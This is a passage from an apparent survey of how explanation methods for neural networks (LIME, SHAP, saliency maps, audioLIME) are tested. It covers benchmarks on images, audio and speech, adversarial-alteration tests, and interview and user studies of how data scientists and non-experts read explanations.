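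The image tests in XAI-Units give a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues placed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise them. When every object appeared equally often with every background, the explanation methods placed 94–96% of the importance on or just around the object for a convolutional network. When certain objects usually appeared with certain backgrounds, the share fell to 50–53%, as it should if the network had learned to use the background. The methods responded to what the network had learned, perhaps because the change in training affected most of the image rather than a small mark. For a transformer, however, they placed only 68–71% of the importance on the object even with balanced backgrounds, and the test can't show whether the network or the explanations were at fault.

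Clark and colleagues' results still show that explanation methods can agree and all be misleading. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network trained with the useless watermark relies on it to recognise dogs. All five methods highlight the watermark, so the developer may take their agreement as confirmation that it does. Even the edge detector, which has no access to the network, would highlight it too. Developers can also deliberately make models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

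These results make a well-known success of explanation methods less conclusive. In 2019, researchers used LRP to argue that a network was recognising horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common on pictures of horses, and the network may well have used it, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP could have highlighted it even if the network had not learned to associate it with horses.

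A developer can check such a finding by applying the same method to a network that had no reason to learn the watermark. A more direct check is to test the network on photographs where the watermark is equally common in both classes. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the fall in AUROC revealed the shortcut without any explanation method. But this test works only if someone already suspects the watermark, and people often turn to explanations because they do not know what to suspect.

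## Tests of explanations for audio and music networks

Explaining an audio network's output requires first choosing which parts of the recording to score. Methods for dividing up photographs often work poorly on spectrograms.

Sounds add up, so when a singer and a guitarist perform together, a single point in the spectrogram can contain energy from both. In a photograph, an object hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, liken overlapping sounds to transparent objects in a picture. They also note that an object in a photograph can fill one connected region, while a pitched sound leaves traces in several places. A voice singing a note at 220 hertz also produces overtones at 440, 660 and 880 hertz, which appear as separate lines with other instruments in between.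 A rectangle around the lowest line would leave out the voice's overtones and include part of the bass guitar.

### SoundLIME

SoundLIME, which Mishra and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies LIME to rectangular pieces of the input, which can be stretches of time, bands of frequency, or blocks limited in both. It originally replaced the pieces it removed with zeros. The explanation consists of the pieces with the largest weights, usually three, which the user can play as sound.

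Mishra and colleagues used SoundLIME to look for faults in two simple singing detectors, a decision tree with 71.4% accuracy and a random forest (many trees that vote) with 76.3%. They cut one-second clips into ten stretches, numbered 0 to 9. In one clip, the singer was audible only in stretches 6 to 9. SoundLIME ranked stretches 6, 9 and 8 highest for the forest, but 0, 4 and 6 for the tree. In a clip with singing only at the start, two of the tree's top three stretches again had no voice in them. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the tree was responding to the onsets of instrumental notes and called it untrustworthy. However, SoundLIME could have given the same results if the tree did use the voice and the explanations were wrong.

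Two findings cast doubt on the explanations. The 62.5% match between SoundLIME and a saliency map in the opening case was higher than the average over 1,349 clips, which was 46.5%. That average is well above the 12.5% expected by chance, but single clips ranged from under 10% to 100%. The explanations also depended on what filled the gaps left by removed pieces of audio. When Mishra and colleagues tried five fills on eight clips in 2020, seven of the clips had no piece that ranked in the top three for all five fills.

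Random sampling adds more variation. With ten stretches of time, SoundLIME's results became stable only with about 50,000 copies. But ten stretches allow just 1,024 different combinations, so running each combination once would have taken less computation and removed the randomness.

In the same study, Mishra and colleagues tested SoundLIME against a known answer, using 50 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and accompaniment. They divided each 1.6-second clip of accompaniment into ten stretches and replaced three with the vocals from the same moment. They kept the 656 clips in which the network correctly detected singing, and checked whether SoundLIME's top three stretches were the three with vocals. The last row of the table shows what random guessing would achieve.

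| Fill for the gaps | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the clip | 34% | 84% |
| Zeros | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the clip | 7% | 63% |
| (Random guess) | 1% | 18% |

SoundLIME did far better than chance but rarely found the whole answer. Mishra and colleagues point out that the network was trained on voices mixed with instruments, so its outputs for these spliced clips were probably less reliable. The answer key may also be too strict. The network estimates whether someone is singing at the midpoint of the clip, so it may hardly use a vocal stretch near the edge. An explanation that omits that stretch could therefore be correct.

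Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the fill that best recovers the vocals, which in this test was the average value. This assumes that the network relies on the voice. If a detector responded to a guitar instead, following the recommendation would mean choosing the fill that best hid this fault.

### audioLIME

Haunschmid and colleagues replaced the rectangles with instruments. Their method, audioLIME, works as follows:

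1. A source-separation program splits the recording into stems, such as vocals, drums, bass and piano.
2. The method makes a new mix for every combination of stems. Four stems give 16 mixes and six give 64.
3. It runs the network on each mix and fits a linear model with one weight per stem.
4. The stem with the highest weight is the explanation, and the user can play it.

Since the method tries every combination, repeated runs on the same stems give the same result. The altered copies also still sound like music, unlike audio made from a spectrogram with rectangular holes.

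To test audioLIME, Haunschmid and colleagues trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano using mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The networks were 99.9% accurate on new mixes with the same pattern but 12.6% accurate when the drums accompanied the piano instead, so they had learned to rely on the drums. For the reversed mixes that the networks labelled as guitar, audioLIME ranked drums as the most important stem more than 99% of the time. This was true with several separation programs and with the original stems. For ten untrained networks, the stem that audioLIME ranked highest varied at random.

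This is good evidence that audioLIME can expose a shortcut, but the test was easy because the planted cause was exactly one stem out of only four to six. A network that relied on the echo of a particular studio would be harder to diagnose, because the echo would be spread over all the stems.

A shorter paper by the same researchers, *audioLIME* (2020), applies the method to two music taggers, networks that label songs by genre, instrument or mood, and describes the explanations as sensible. In the longer paper, Haunschmid and colleagues examined how a tagger scored hip-hop, using 478 three-second snippets from six songs. The vocals had the most influence on a high hip-hop score, while drums and bass mattered less. Results with the original stems were very similar, so the separation program probably didn't cause this pattern. But nobody knew the correct explanation for the tagger's scores.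 The researchers also warn that not just any voice would necessarily raise the score, and that audioLIME cannot show which quality of the vocals mattered.

### Looking for a hidden alteration

A year later, Praher and colleagues, including Widmer, argued that the demonstrations of SoundLIME and audioLIME are weak evidence because they mainly show that the explanations matched expectations. In their own tests, they altered the input to change a singing detector's output, so they knew where the alteration was. They then ran LIME on the altered clip, with the spectrogram cut into 20 segments.

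They began with crude alterations, drawing symbols on the spectrograms of clips without singing until the network classified them as containing a voice. In their examples, LIME's top three segments covered the drawings, which on its own would suggest that LIME works.

The other experiments used adversarial examples, inputs with a change so slight that people hardly notice it, although it reverses the network's answer. A program searches for an alteration $\delta$ to the clip $x$ that makes this sum small:

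$$\|\delta\|^2 + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

The first term measures the size of the alteration. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the network's output approaches the wrong answer $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The program succeeded for 60.5% of clips when it altered the waveform and 28.4% when it altered the spectrogram. For each kind of alteration, Praher and colleagues used 20 successful cases from each of 16 songs, half of them originally with singing and half without.

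These alterations can be spread over the whole clip, so the researchers tested which parts mattered. They added the alteration to the original clip only in LIME's top three segments. If those segments explained the new output, this partial alteration should reproduce it. They repeated the test with every segment that had a positive LIME weight, and then with the same number of segments chosen by the size of the alteration in them. The table shows how often the output changed.

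| Change in output | Altered input | LIME's top three | All positive LIME segments | Same number, chosen by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing segments by size also did better than LIME for almost every fixed number of segments from one to 20. With LIME's choices, the researchers needed nearly all 20 segments to change the output close to 100% of the time. A real user couldn't choose by size, because that requires knowing the alteration. Still, the comparison shows that smaller sets of segments were often enough to change the output and that LIME didn't select them.

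In the localisation experiment, Praher and colleagues kept only the one, three or five segments with the largest alterations, and used only clips for which these were enough to change the output. They had LIME select the same number of segments. With a single altered segment, LIME found it in fewer than half of the clips, compared with 5% expected from guessing. With three or five altered segments, LIME rarely found them all.

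They also tested whether LIME's fidelity score could warn users about a bad explanation. This score measures how well the linear model reproduces the network's outputs for the altered copies, where 1 is a perfect fit. Among the clips with one altered segment, the score averaged only slightly higher when LIME found the right segment, and the ranges overlapped heavily. A user therefore could not tell a correct explanation from a wrong one by its score. The linear model can fit most of the copies well and still rank the segments wrongly.

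### The same test with thirteen methods on images

In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022), Hoedt, Praher and colleagues extended the test to five image networks and 13 explanation methods. The methods were LIME, the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and nine versions of the last three that average over noisy copies of the image. To compare the methods fairly, they averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment. For audio, they again used only LIME.

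The table shows how often the altered parts of the top three segments were enough to change the network's answer. Each image had about 11 segments, which followed outlines in the image.

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 69% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| VGG16 | 55% | 41% | 41% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 36% |
| DenseNet161 | 38% | 22% | 23% | 19% |
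| Inception v3 | 41% | 28% | 27% | 28% |

LIME did best on every network but still failed in most cases on the three newest ones. Its lead depended on how the researchers divided the images into segments. With 16 equal squares, the four methods scored within about five percentage points of one another on each network, and none exceeded 44%. Part of the drop in scores is due to the test itself, since three squares cover about 19% of an image and three of 11 outlined segments cover about 27% on average. But when the researchers compared equal shares of the segments, LIME still did better with outlines and the other methods did better with squares. Averaging over noisy copies raised the score of integrated gradients on ResNet-50 from 27% to 33% but lowered that of guided backpropagation on DenseNet161 from 19% to 14%.

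On images, all the standard methods did at least as well as choosing segments by size, whereas LIME on audio did not. But when only one segment contained the alteration, the image methods missed it in most cases. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that their results disprove the general claim that a method can faithfully explain any classifier, and they recommend always comparing several methods. A comparison can reveal that methods conflict, but in this experiment it would not have shown a user which segment was altered.

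### Speech and machine noise

In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, presented at the speech conference Interspeech in August 2025, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether a single method gives stable results. For each of three tasks, they trained nine versions of a speech network that differed only in their random seed. The tasks were to recognise the speaker's gender, the speaker's identity, and the action, object and location in a spoken command. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task. For each pair of versions, the researchers compared the 20% of the input with the highest scores. Random scores would overlap by about 20%.

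The tests covered the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion on three forms of input: the waveform, the spectrogram, and the network's early summary of the sound. The overlap was mostly below 60%. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent, and LIME was often barely better than random. The choice of method generally mattered more than the form of input.

LIME and occlusion gave much more consistent results for spoken commands when they replaced whole words instead of tiny slices of sound. Calculating scores for the slices and then adding them up within each word didn't help. In a command such as "turn on the kitchen lights", a few words determine the answer, so removing one of them has a clear effect. Removing a 10-millisecond slice of a word changes very little, because the rest of the word is still there.

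For gender and speaker identity, no combination was consistently reliable. Shen and colleagues assume that versions with the same training data and nearly the same outputs rely on the same parts of a recording. They may not, because a speaker's voice is present throughout a sentence, and one version could rely on the beginning and another on the end. Low overlap could then reflect a real difference between the networks. The study also doesn't measure whether different methods agree or whether the consistent word scores are faithful.

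In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) compared six gradient-based methods on one network. The network detects Parkinson's disease from speech with an accuracy of about 81%, based on recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy people. Keeping only the sound that a method highlighted raised the network's confidence in 65% to 79% of recordings, depending on the method. Mancini and colleagues considered the methods broadly comparable, given how much the results varied between groups of speakers. Yet in their example, the methods highlighted different parts of the spectrogram.

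Explanations can therefore disagree even when their faithfulness scores are similar. If signs of the disease occur in many places, several different selections may be enough for the network, and the scores cannot show which one it relied on most. After inspecting the maps themselves, Mancini and colleagues also found them hard to interpret and concluded that they would not help experts much, but they did not test this with doctors. In October 2026, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* said that an earlier comparison of LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on sound showed that the methods can provide complementary evidence. That is possible, but different maps complement one another only if each is right about something, which cannot be established from their differences alone.

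A good saliency map can also get a low faithfulness score. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, trained a network to detect a burst of noise in speech. In their example, Gradient SHAP clearly marked the burst. When they removed the points it marked, though, the network's output typically fell very little, because enough noise remained between those points for the network to detect.

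The researchers had more difficulty with networks that detect computer-generated voices, where nobody knows in advance which sounds should matter. To make the explanation maps easier to read, they selected whole phonemes instead of scattered points. For voices from the program FastSpeech 2, removing the points marked by integrated gradients lowered the network's output by only 0.001, while removing whole phonemes chosen with the same method lowered it by 0.35. Removing random phonemes lowered it by 0.27, so most of the gain came from removing larger pieces rather than from choosing the right ones. For another program, Tacotron 2, removing phonemes chosen with the plain gradient lowered the output less than removing random ones (0.015 against 0.037).

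*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, from January 2026, compares integrated gradients, occlusion, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on a network that detects faulty machines by their sound. The researchers replaced one band of frequencies at a time with zeros, retrained the network and recorded how its predictions changed. They checked whether each method gave high scores to the bands with the largest effect. Occlusion matched these effects best, and the gradient-based methods often missed them.

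The design favours occlusion, which also measures the effect of removing part of the input. As Han and colleagues found with tabular data, a method tends to do well when the test resembles it. Retraining is also a problem because the new network can learn to use other bands. If two bands carry the same information, removing either one may have little effect on the retrained network, even if the original network relied heavily on it.

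### Are altered recordings an unfair test?

Praher and colleagues' results would matter less if LIME failed only because adversarial examples are unusual, since it could still work on ordinary songs. A network may respond erratically to sounds unlike any in its training data, and LIME's linear model may then fit the network's outputs poorly.

However, LIME depends on unusual inputs even when it explains an ordinary song, because the fill in its altered copies has its own sound. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested different fills on three networks that recognise 527 kinds of sound. When they replaced a whole recording with zeros, the top label was "silence" for two networks and "music" for the third. When they used the average loudness of each frequency, one network labelled 857 of 1,100 recordings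 "mains hum". When they used random noise, the most common labels were "white noise" and "static".

They also made partly masked copies and compared all 527 scores for each copy with those for the original and the completely masked recording. If masking only removed evidence, the scores should move along a straight line between those two sets of scores. Instead, 41% to 77% of the movement was away from that line, depending on the network and the fill.

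The figure of up to 77% shows that the network responds to the fill as a sound, but it doesn't measure how much this distorts an explanation. Suppose a network gives scores for "dog" and "hum". It gives the original recording (3, 0), the completely masked one (0, 0), and a half-masked copy (1.5, 2). The half-masked copy is 2.5 units from the completely masked recording and 2 units from the line, a ratio of 80%. Yet its dog score is exactly halfway, as a linear model would predict, so an explanation of that score could still be accurate. García-Peguinho and colleagues also found that training a network on spectrograms with strips set to zero made its response to zeros more stable, but made little difference with the other fills.

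A more serious problem with the adversarial tests is that LIME estimates how much each segment contributes to the output, while the answer key identifies the alteration that changed the network's answer. Suppose a singing detector adds up evidence from each segment and reports a voice when the total exceeds 0.5. A violin in segment A contributes 0.4, so the detector initially reports no voice. An alteration in segment B then adds 0.2, and the detector reports singing. With a neutral fill, LIME gives A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.2. It correctly ranks A first, because the violin supplies most of the output, but the test counts this as a failure because only the alteration in B changed the answer.

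A fairer version would fill the gaps with sound from the original clip. A's weight would then be 0 and B's would be 0.2. This mismatch may also explain why LIME found the drawings, if they supplied much of the output. It may also explain why choosing by size did so well, since that method uses only the difference between the two clips. The published results don't show how many of LIME's failures this mismatch caused.

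Even so, the failures matter to users. Someone who asks why a detector reported singing in an instrumental piece usually wants to know what caused the mistake. LIME may highlight the violin when the cause is a faint sound elsewhere, and the user has no unaltered copy to compare with the recording.

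## Interviews and surveys with people who use explanation tools

People who use explanation methods at work don't know the correct explanation in advance, so when two methods disagree, they have to decide which to believe. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about this for half an hour each. The interviewees worked at three American companies in technology and finance, and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients to understand models and explain them to managers and customers.

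Of the 25 interviewees, 22 (88%) said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement. These percentages probably overstate how common this is among data scientists in general, because Krishna and colleagues recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, and someone who runs only one method never sees a disagreement. The answers also don't measure the share of predictions on which methods disagree, since each interviewee decided what "often" meant.

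### What data scientists count as disagreement

Twenty-one of the interviewees considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They usually looked at the top five to ten and counted a difference in this set as disagreement. Nineteen interviewees counted a difference in the signs of the top features as disagreement, and 18 counted a difference in their order. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

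All but one participant said that scores are not comparable across methods, because each method measures something different. Yet they expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in what order. That expectation is too strong, since methods that measure different things can also rank features differently.

One interviewee described two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan in the first explanation and against it in the second. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. But whether the prediction is trustworthy can't depend on which explanation method the data scientist ran.

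### Choosing between two explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Each pair showed two bar charts, produced by different methods, that explained the same prediction of high risk. Participants also got a short description of each method and links to the original papers.

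Participants judged that the two explanations completely agreed in 4% of responses, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. Krishna and colleagues selected the cases instead of drawing them at random, and they describe the selection in different ways, so these percentages don't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. The judgments fit the computed measures of agreement. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared it with integrated gradients saw disagreement.

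Participants who didn't choose "completely agree" also had to say which of the two explanations they would rely on, or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was offered and gradient times input in 7.0%. "It depends" made up 38% of the answers.

Most of the reasons they gave had little to do with whether the explanation was faithful:

- **Reputation (33%):** they thought one method was better in general, for example because its theory was more rigorous or its paper was more recent.
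- **Intuition (32%):** one explanation looked more plausible to them.
- **Habit (23%):** they used LIME and SHAP for tables, and often gave no further reason.

Reputation has some value as a guide. KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values on COMPAS, so someone who wants those would be right to choose it. The rule about tables is harder to defend because Han and colleagues' recommendation depends on whether the features are binary or continuous, and COMPAS has both kinds. Intuition is the riskiest of the three because a user who always picks the more plausible explanation will discard one that reveals something unexpected, such as a model's reliance on race.

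Some participants who answered "it depends" gave better reasons. One said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline person or a description of the model's behaviour close to the input, the distinction that the mathematical results support. Others wanted to see the feature values or ask an expert. The study may have encouraged participants to rely on reputation, because they could not run the model, change an input or test either explanation.

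### The figure of 86%

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them. This figure comes from only part of the sample. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the questions about disagreement. Fourteen said they encountered it, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

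The 86% figure is based on only 14 of the 25 participants. Of these 14, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way of resolving disagreements, and two used measures such as fidelity. The first two groups total 12 people, which is 86% of the 14 but only 48% of all 25. Even if the 14 were a random sample of people who encounter disagreement, the true share in those two groups could plausibly be anywhere between about 60% and 96%.

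The personal rules also varied in quality. Results in research papers might indicate whether a method is faithful, but good software documentation does not. An early version of Krishna and colleagues' paper called these rules "arbitrary", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version uses the milder "ad hoc". The two participants who relied on measurements did not necessarily have a solution either, because a faithfulness test can favour whichever method most resembles it.

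The best-supported finding is that none of the 14 described an established procedure for resolving disagreements. It provides almost no evidence about audio, though, because only one of the 19 respondents applied explanation methods to sound, while 16 applied them to tables and 11 to images.

### How data scientists read the charts

Self-reports can't show whether people read explanations correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well 11 data scientists at a large technology company read them by planting faults in a dataset. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP on a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. A GAM's curves are the model itself, so they are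 not post hoc explanations.

Kaur and colleagues based the faults on interviews with six other data scientists about common problems in their work. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might fill in missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
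|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants did best on the problem of the old data, which a careful person could notice without any explanation. The last four problems were faults in the data that the charts could help reveal. Participants noticed something wrong in only 11 of 44 chances on these problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Still, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

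One participant compared average ages, found that the result matched SHAP's, and wrote "All's good!" The two agreed because both reflected the same planted fault. SHAP's explanation was correct, since the model did rely on the age of 38, but the participant failed to see that it revealed a problem. Other participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did and were no less willing to deploy the model.

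The survey asked participants to describe what the chart axes meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. Another 23.4% only repeated the axis label, and 54.6% misunderstood it, often taking the scores for the model's predictions. These figures combine SHAP and the GAM, so they don't show how well people understand SHAP alone. They may also understate how much participants understood, because someone who repeats the label in a long survey may understand more than they write. But more than half described the axis incorrectly even though they had a tutorial available.

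On questions with a correct answer, such as which feature ranked third, the GAM group did better than the SHAP group. People with more machine learning experience also did better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, so it is a rough indication of who can read a chart, but it is a poor guide to whether they will notice what is wrong with the model.

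A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had a more encouraging result. Most of the ten practitioners interviewed could use a new explanation tool to answer questions about a model, but they struggled with background concepts such as how common each class is before considering any evidence. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need well-designed tutorials, though Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that a tutorial alone may not be enough.

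### Who sees explanations in deployed systems

Most of this research has involved specialists, partly because they were the people who received explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and roughly 30 others described how their organisations used them. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience for the explanations, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Explanations rarely reached the people affected by a decision.

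One company used Shapley values to explain credit models. Before launch, its clients' risk analysts checked that the model relied on the same features a human would. Customer support could in principle tell an applicant that, say, 55% of a decision came from their age, but the company did not yet show applicants such explanations. A percentage like this could mislead anyone who took it as advice, as in the earlier credit example.

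Another company examined heatmaps from a network that detects drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found that a detector of raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The heatmaps were useful for single videos, but the engineers could not combine them across 100 million frames.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often conflicted with the judgment of experts, which organisations treated as the standard. Some took too long to compute, and some could reveal private data. An organisation that shows people only the explanations its experts find plausible may hide faithful ones that reveal the model relied on something it shouldn't have.

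The interviews predate the current generation of AI systems, and most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. The interviews therefore can't show how many organisations give explanations to customers today, especially after the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on automated credit assessments.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys suggest that users still lack a reliable way to choose and check explanations. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 34 researchers and practitioners, each of whom described a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common approach, but the 24 respondents who used it named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen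 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only ten cited rigorous research.

Fifteen of the 34 participants checked explanations against expert knowledge, 12 used quantitative measures, and four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

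Most still found the methods useful. Fifteen said explanations had helped significantly, and 11 said they had helped moderately. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only four of 15 experts on language models and other text systems said their explanation methods met their goals. The two results are compatible, because a method can help someone without fully meeting their goals. But neither result shows that the explanations were correct. A developer might find a real bug using a wrong explanation, or feel reassured by one and miss a bug.

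Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% reported faithfulness tests, but only 11% included a user study, and fewer than 1% dealt with speech or other audio. The model's answers matched those of human readers on 22 of 25 sample questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

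### From trained users to non-experts

People without training are likely to misread explanations even more than data scientists do when both groups see the same charts. A SHAP chart makes sense only to someone who knows what the score measures and what it is compared with. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with less experience made more mistakes.

However, some of the specialists' errors came from habits that non-experts may not share, such as trusting a tool because colleagues use it. Knowing the subject can matter as much as knowing the method. A survey participant with only two months of machine learning experience worried about the jump in predicted income around age 38, because people in that group would soon grow older. Similarly, a singer might notice that a highlighted sound is not a voice when an engineer would miss it.

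Non-experts may also understand explanations better when the explanations are designed for them. Some organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study were interested in telling people what change would have reversed a decision, because they thought end users could easily understand such explanations. Only a test with end users could confirm this.

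## Experiments with non-experts on images, text and tables

Researchers who test explanations on people outside machine learning measure different things. Some ask which explanation people prefer, some ask people to predict the model's output, and others check whether people can make sense of a highlighted picture at all. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Which explanations people prefer

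In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to compare explanations of four neural networks. The networks classified objects in photographs, the sentiment of tweets, single spoken words, and heartbeats in electrical recordings of the heart. For each question, participants saw an input, the network's output and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

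Five of the six methods marked parts of the input. The sixth showed training examples that produced similar activity in the network. For a recording of the word "yes", these would usually be other recordings of "yes". For sound, the researchers made videos that played each recording while a bar moved across a drawing of its waveform, with the important stretches highlighted. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was an option.

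| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Gradient saliency map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

Every choice has one winner, so each column averages about 50%. Explanations that showed similar training examples won everywhere except on tweets, where the most similar examples could seem unrelated to the original tweet. LIME won there by marking individual words as positive or negative.

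The audio result shows only that people prefer similar recordings to a highlighted waveform, which few people can read. Jeyakumar and colleagues left LIME out of the audio comparison because adapting it would have been difficult, and they did not test explanations that play only the important part of a recording.

People may also reject an explanation because it faithfully shows that the network used something seemingly irrelevant. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that some methods highlighted the sky around an aeroplane, or a silent part of a recording. If the network did use the sky, a developer needs to know that. An explanation by example would probably show other aeroplanes in other skies, and a reader could easily conclude that the network had recognised the aeroplane. Examples show which inputs the network treats as similar, but not which shared features it relies on.

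People's preferences are also a poor guide to their performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. The explanations for these gave an irrelevant reason, such as the weather, which participants had learned to treat as a warning sign.

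Participants liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images. But back-to-back mistakes made up a larger share of their mistakes with sentences and images than with trees. This suggests that trees made it easier to see what had gone wrong, although they took longer to read. The larger share doesn't mean people made more mistakes overall with sentences. The researchers found no sign that people did better with the format they personally preferred.

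In a second experiment with 60 people, the assistant chose the explanation format at each junction. One version used only the participant's stated preferences, and another also considered which formats that person had made mistakes with. People accepted wrong advice more often and took longer routes when the assistant used only their preferences. Silva and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand, so their results apply to formats, not to explanation methods such as LIME or SHAP.

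### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation shows more directly whether people have learned something about a model, but it is hard to use with photographs because people can often guess the output from the picture. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which participants studied saliency maps along with a network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new images. Across several tasks, maps with higher faithfulness scores did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets people did worse with them. The maps also differed in how complex they looked, which may have hidden an effect of faithfulness.

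*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, reports that the heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' study helped people detect a network's biases and work out its visual strategies, but not understand its failures. A heatmap can show that a network relies on the background, but not what the network confused it with.

Hase and Bansal (2020) suggested two reasons why explanations may fail to help: the explanations may be poor, or people may not remember all the cases they have seen. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, point out that nobody had checked these reasons, and they studied how people actually reason with explanations. Their 335 participants predicted how a model would classify wines, forest plots or people's incomes from five features. The explanations came from LIME or SHAP, and there were three groups:

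- **No explanation:** participants saw only the values of the features.
- **Importance:** they also saw how strongly each feature supported the model's output, but no evidence against it.
- **Signed scores:** they saw how strongly each feature counted towards one label or the other.

Suppose a model rates a wine as poor because its vinegar taste contributes 4 towards "poor" and its alcohol contributes 3 towards "good". Someone who sees these signed scores can work out the model's rating by comparing them. Importance scores would instead show 4 for vinegar and 0 for alcohol, so the person would still need to know whether this much vinegar leads the model to rate the wine "good" or "poor".

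Participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the output for 18 cases with their explanation and 18 without it. They did all of this twice. When explanations were shown, participants given signed scores did better than those given no explanation, and slightly better than those given importance scores. This is weak evidence of understanding, because signed scores can reveal the answer. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw signed scores roughly added up the bars, and one chose a label because there was "more blue".

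The cases without explanations are better evidence. People who had practised with either kind of explanation predicted these cases more accurately than people who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned something about the model that they could use later. The size and certainty of the differences varied between datasets.

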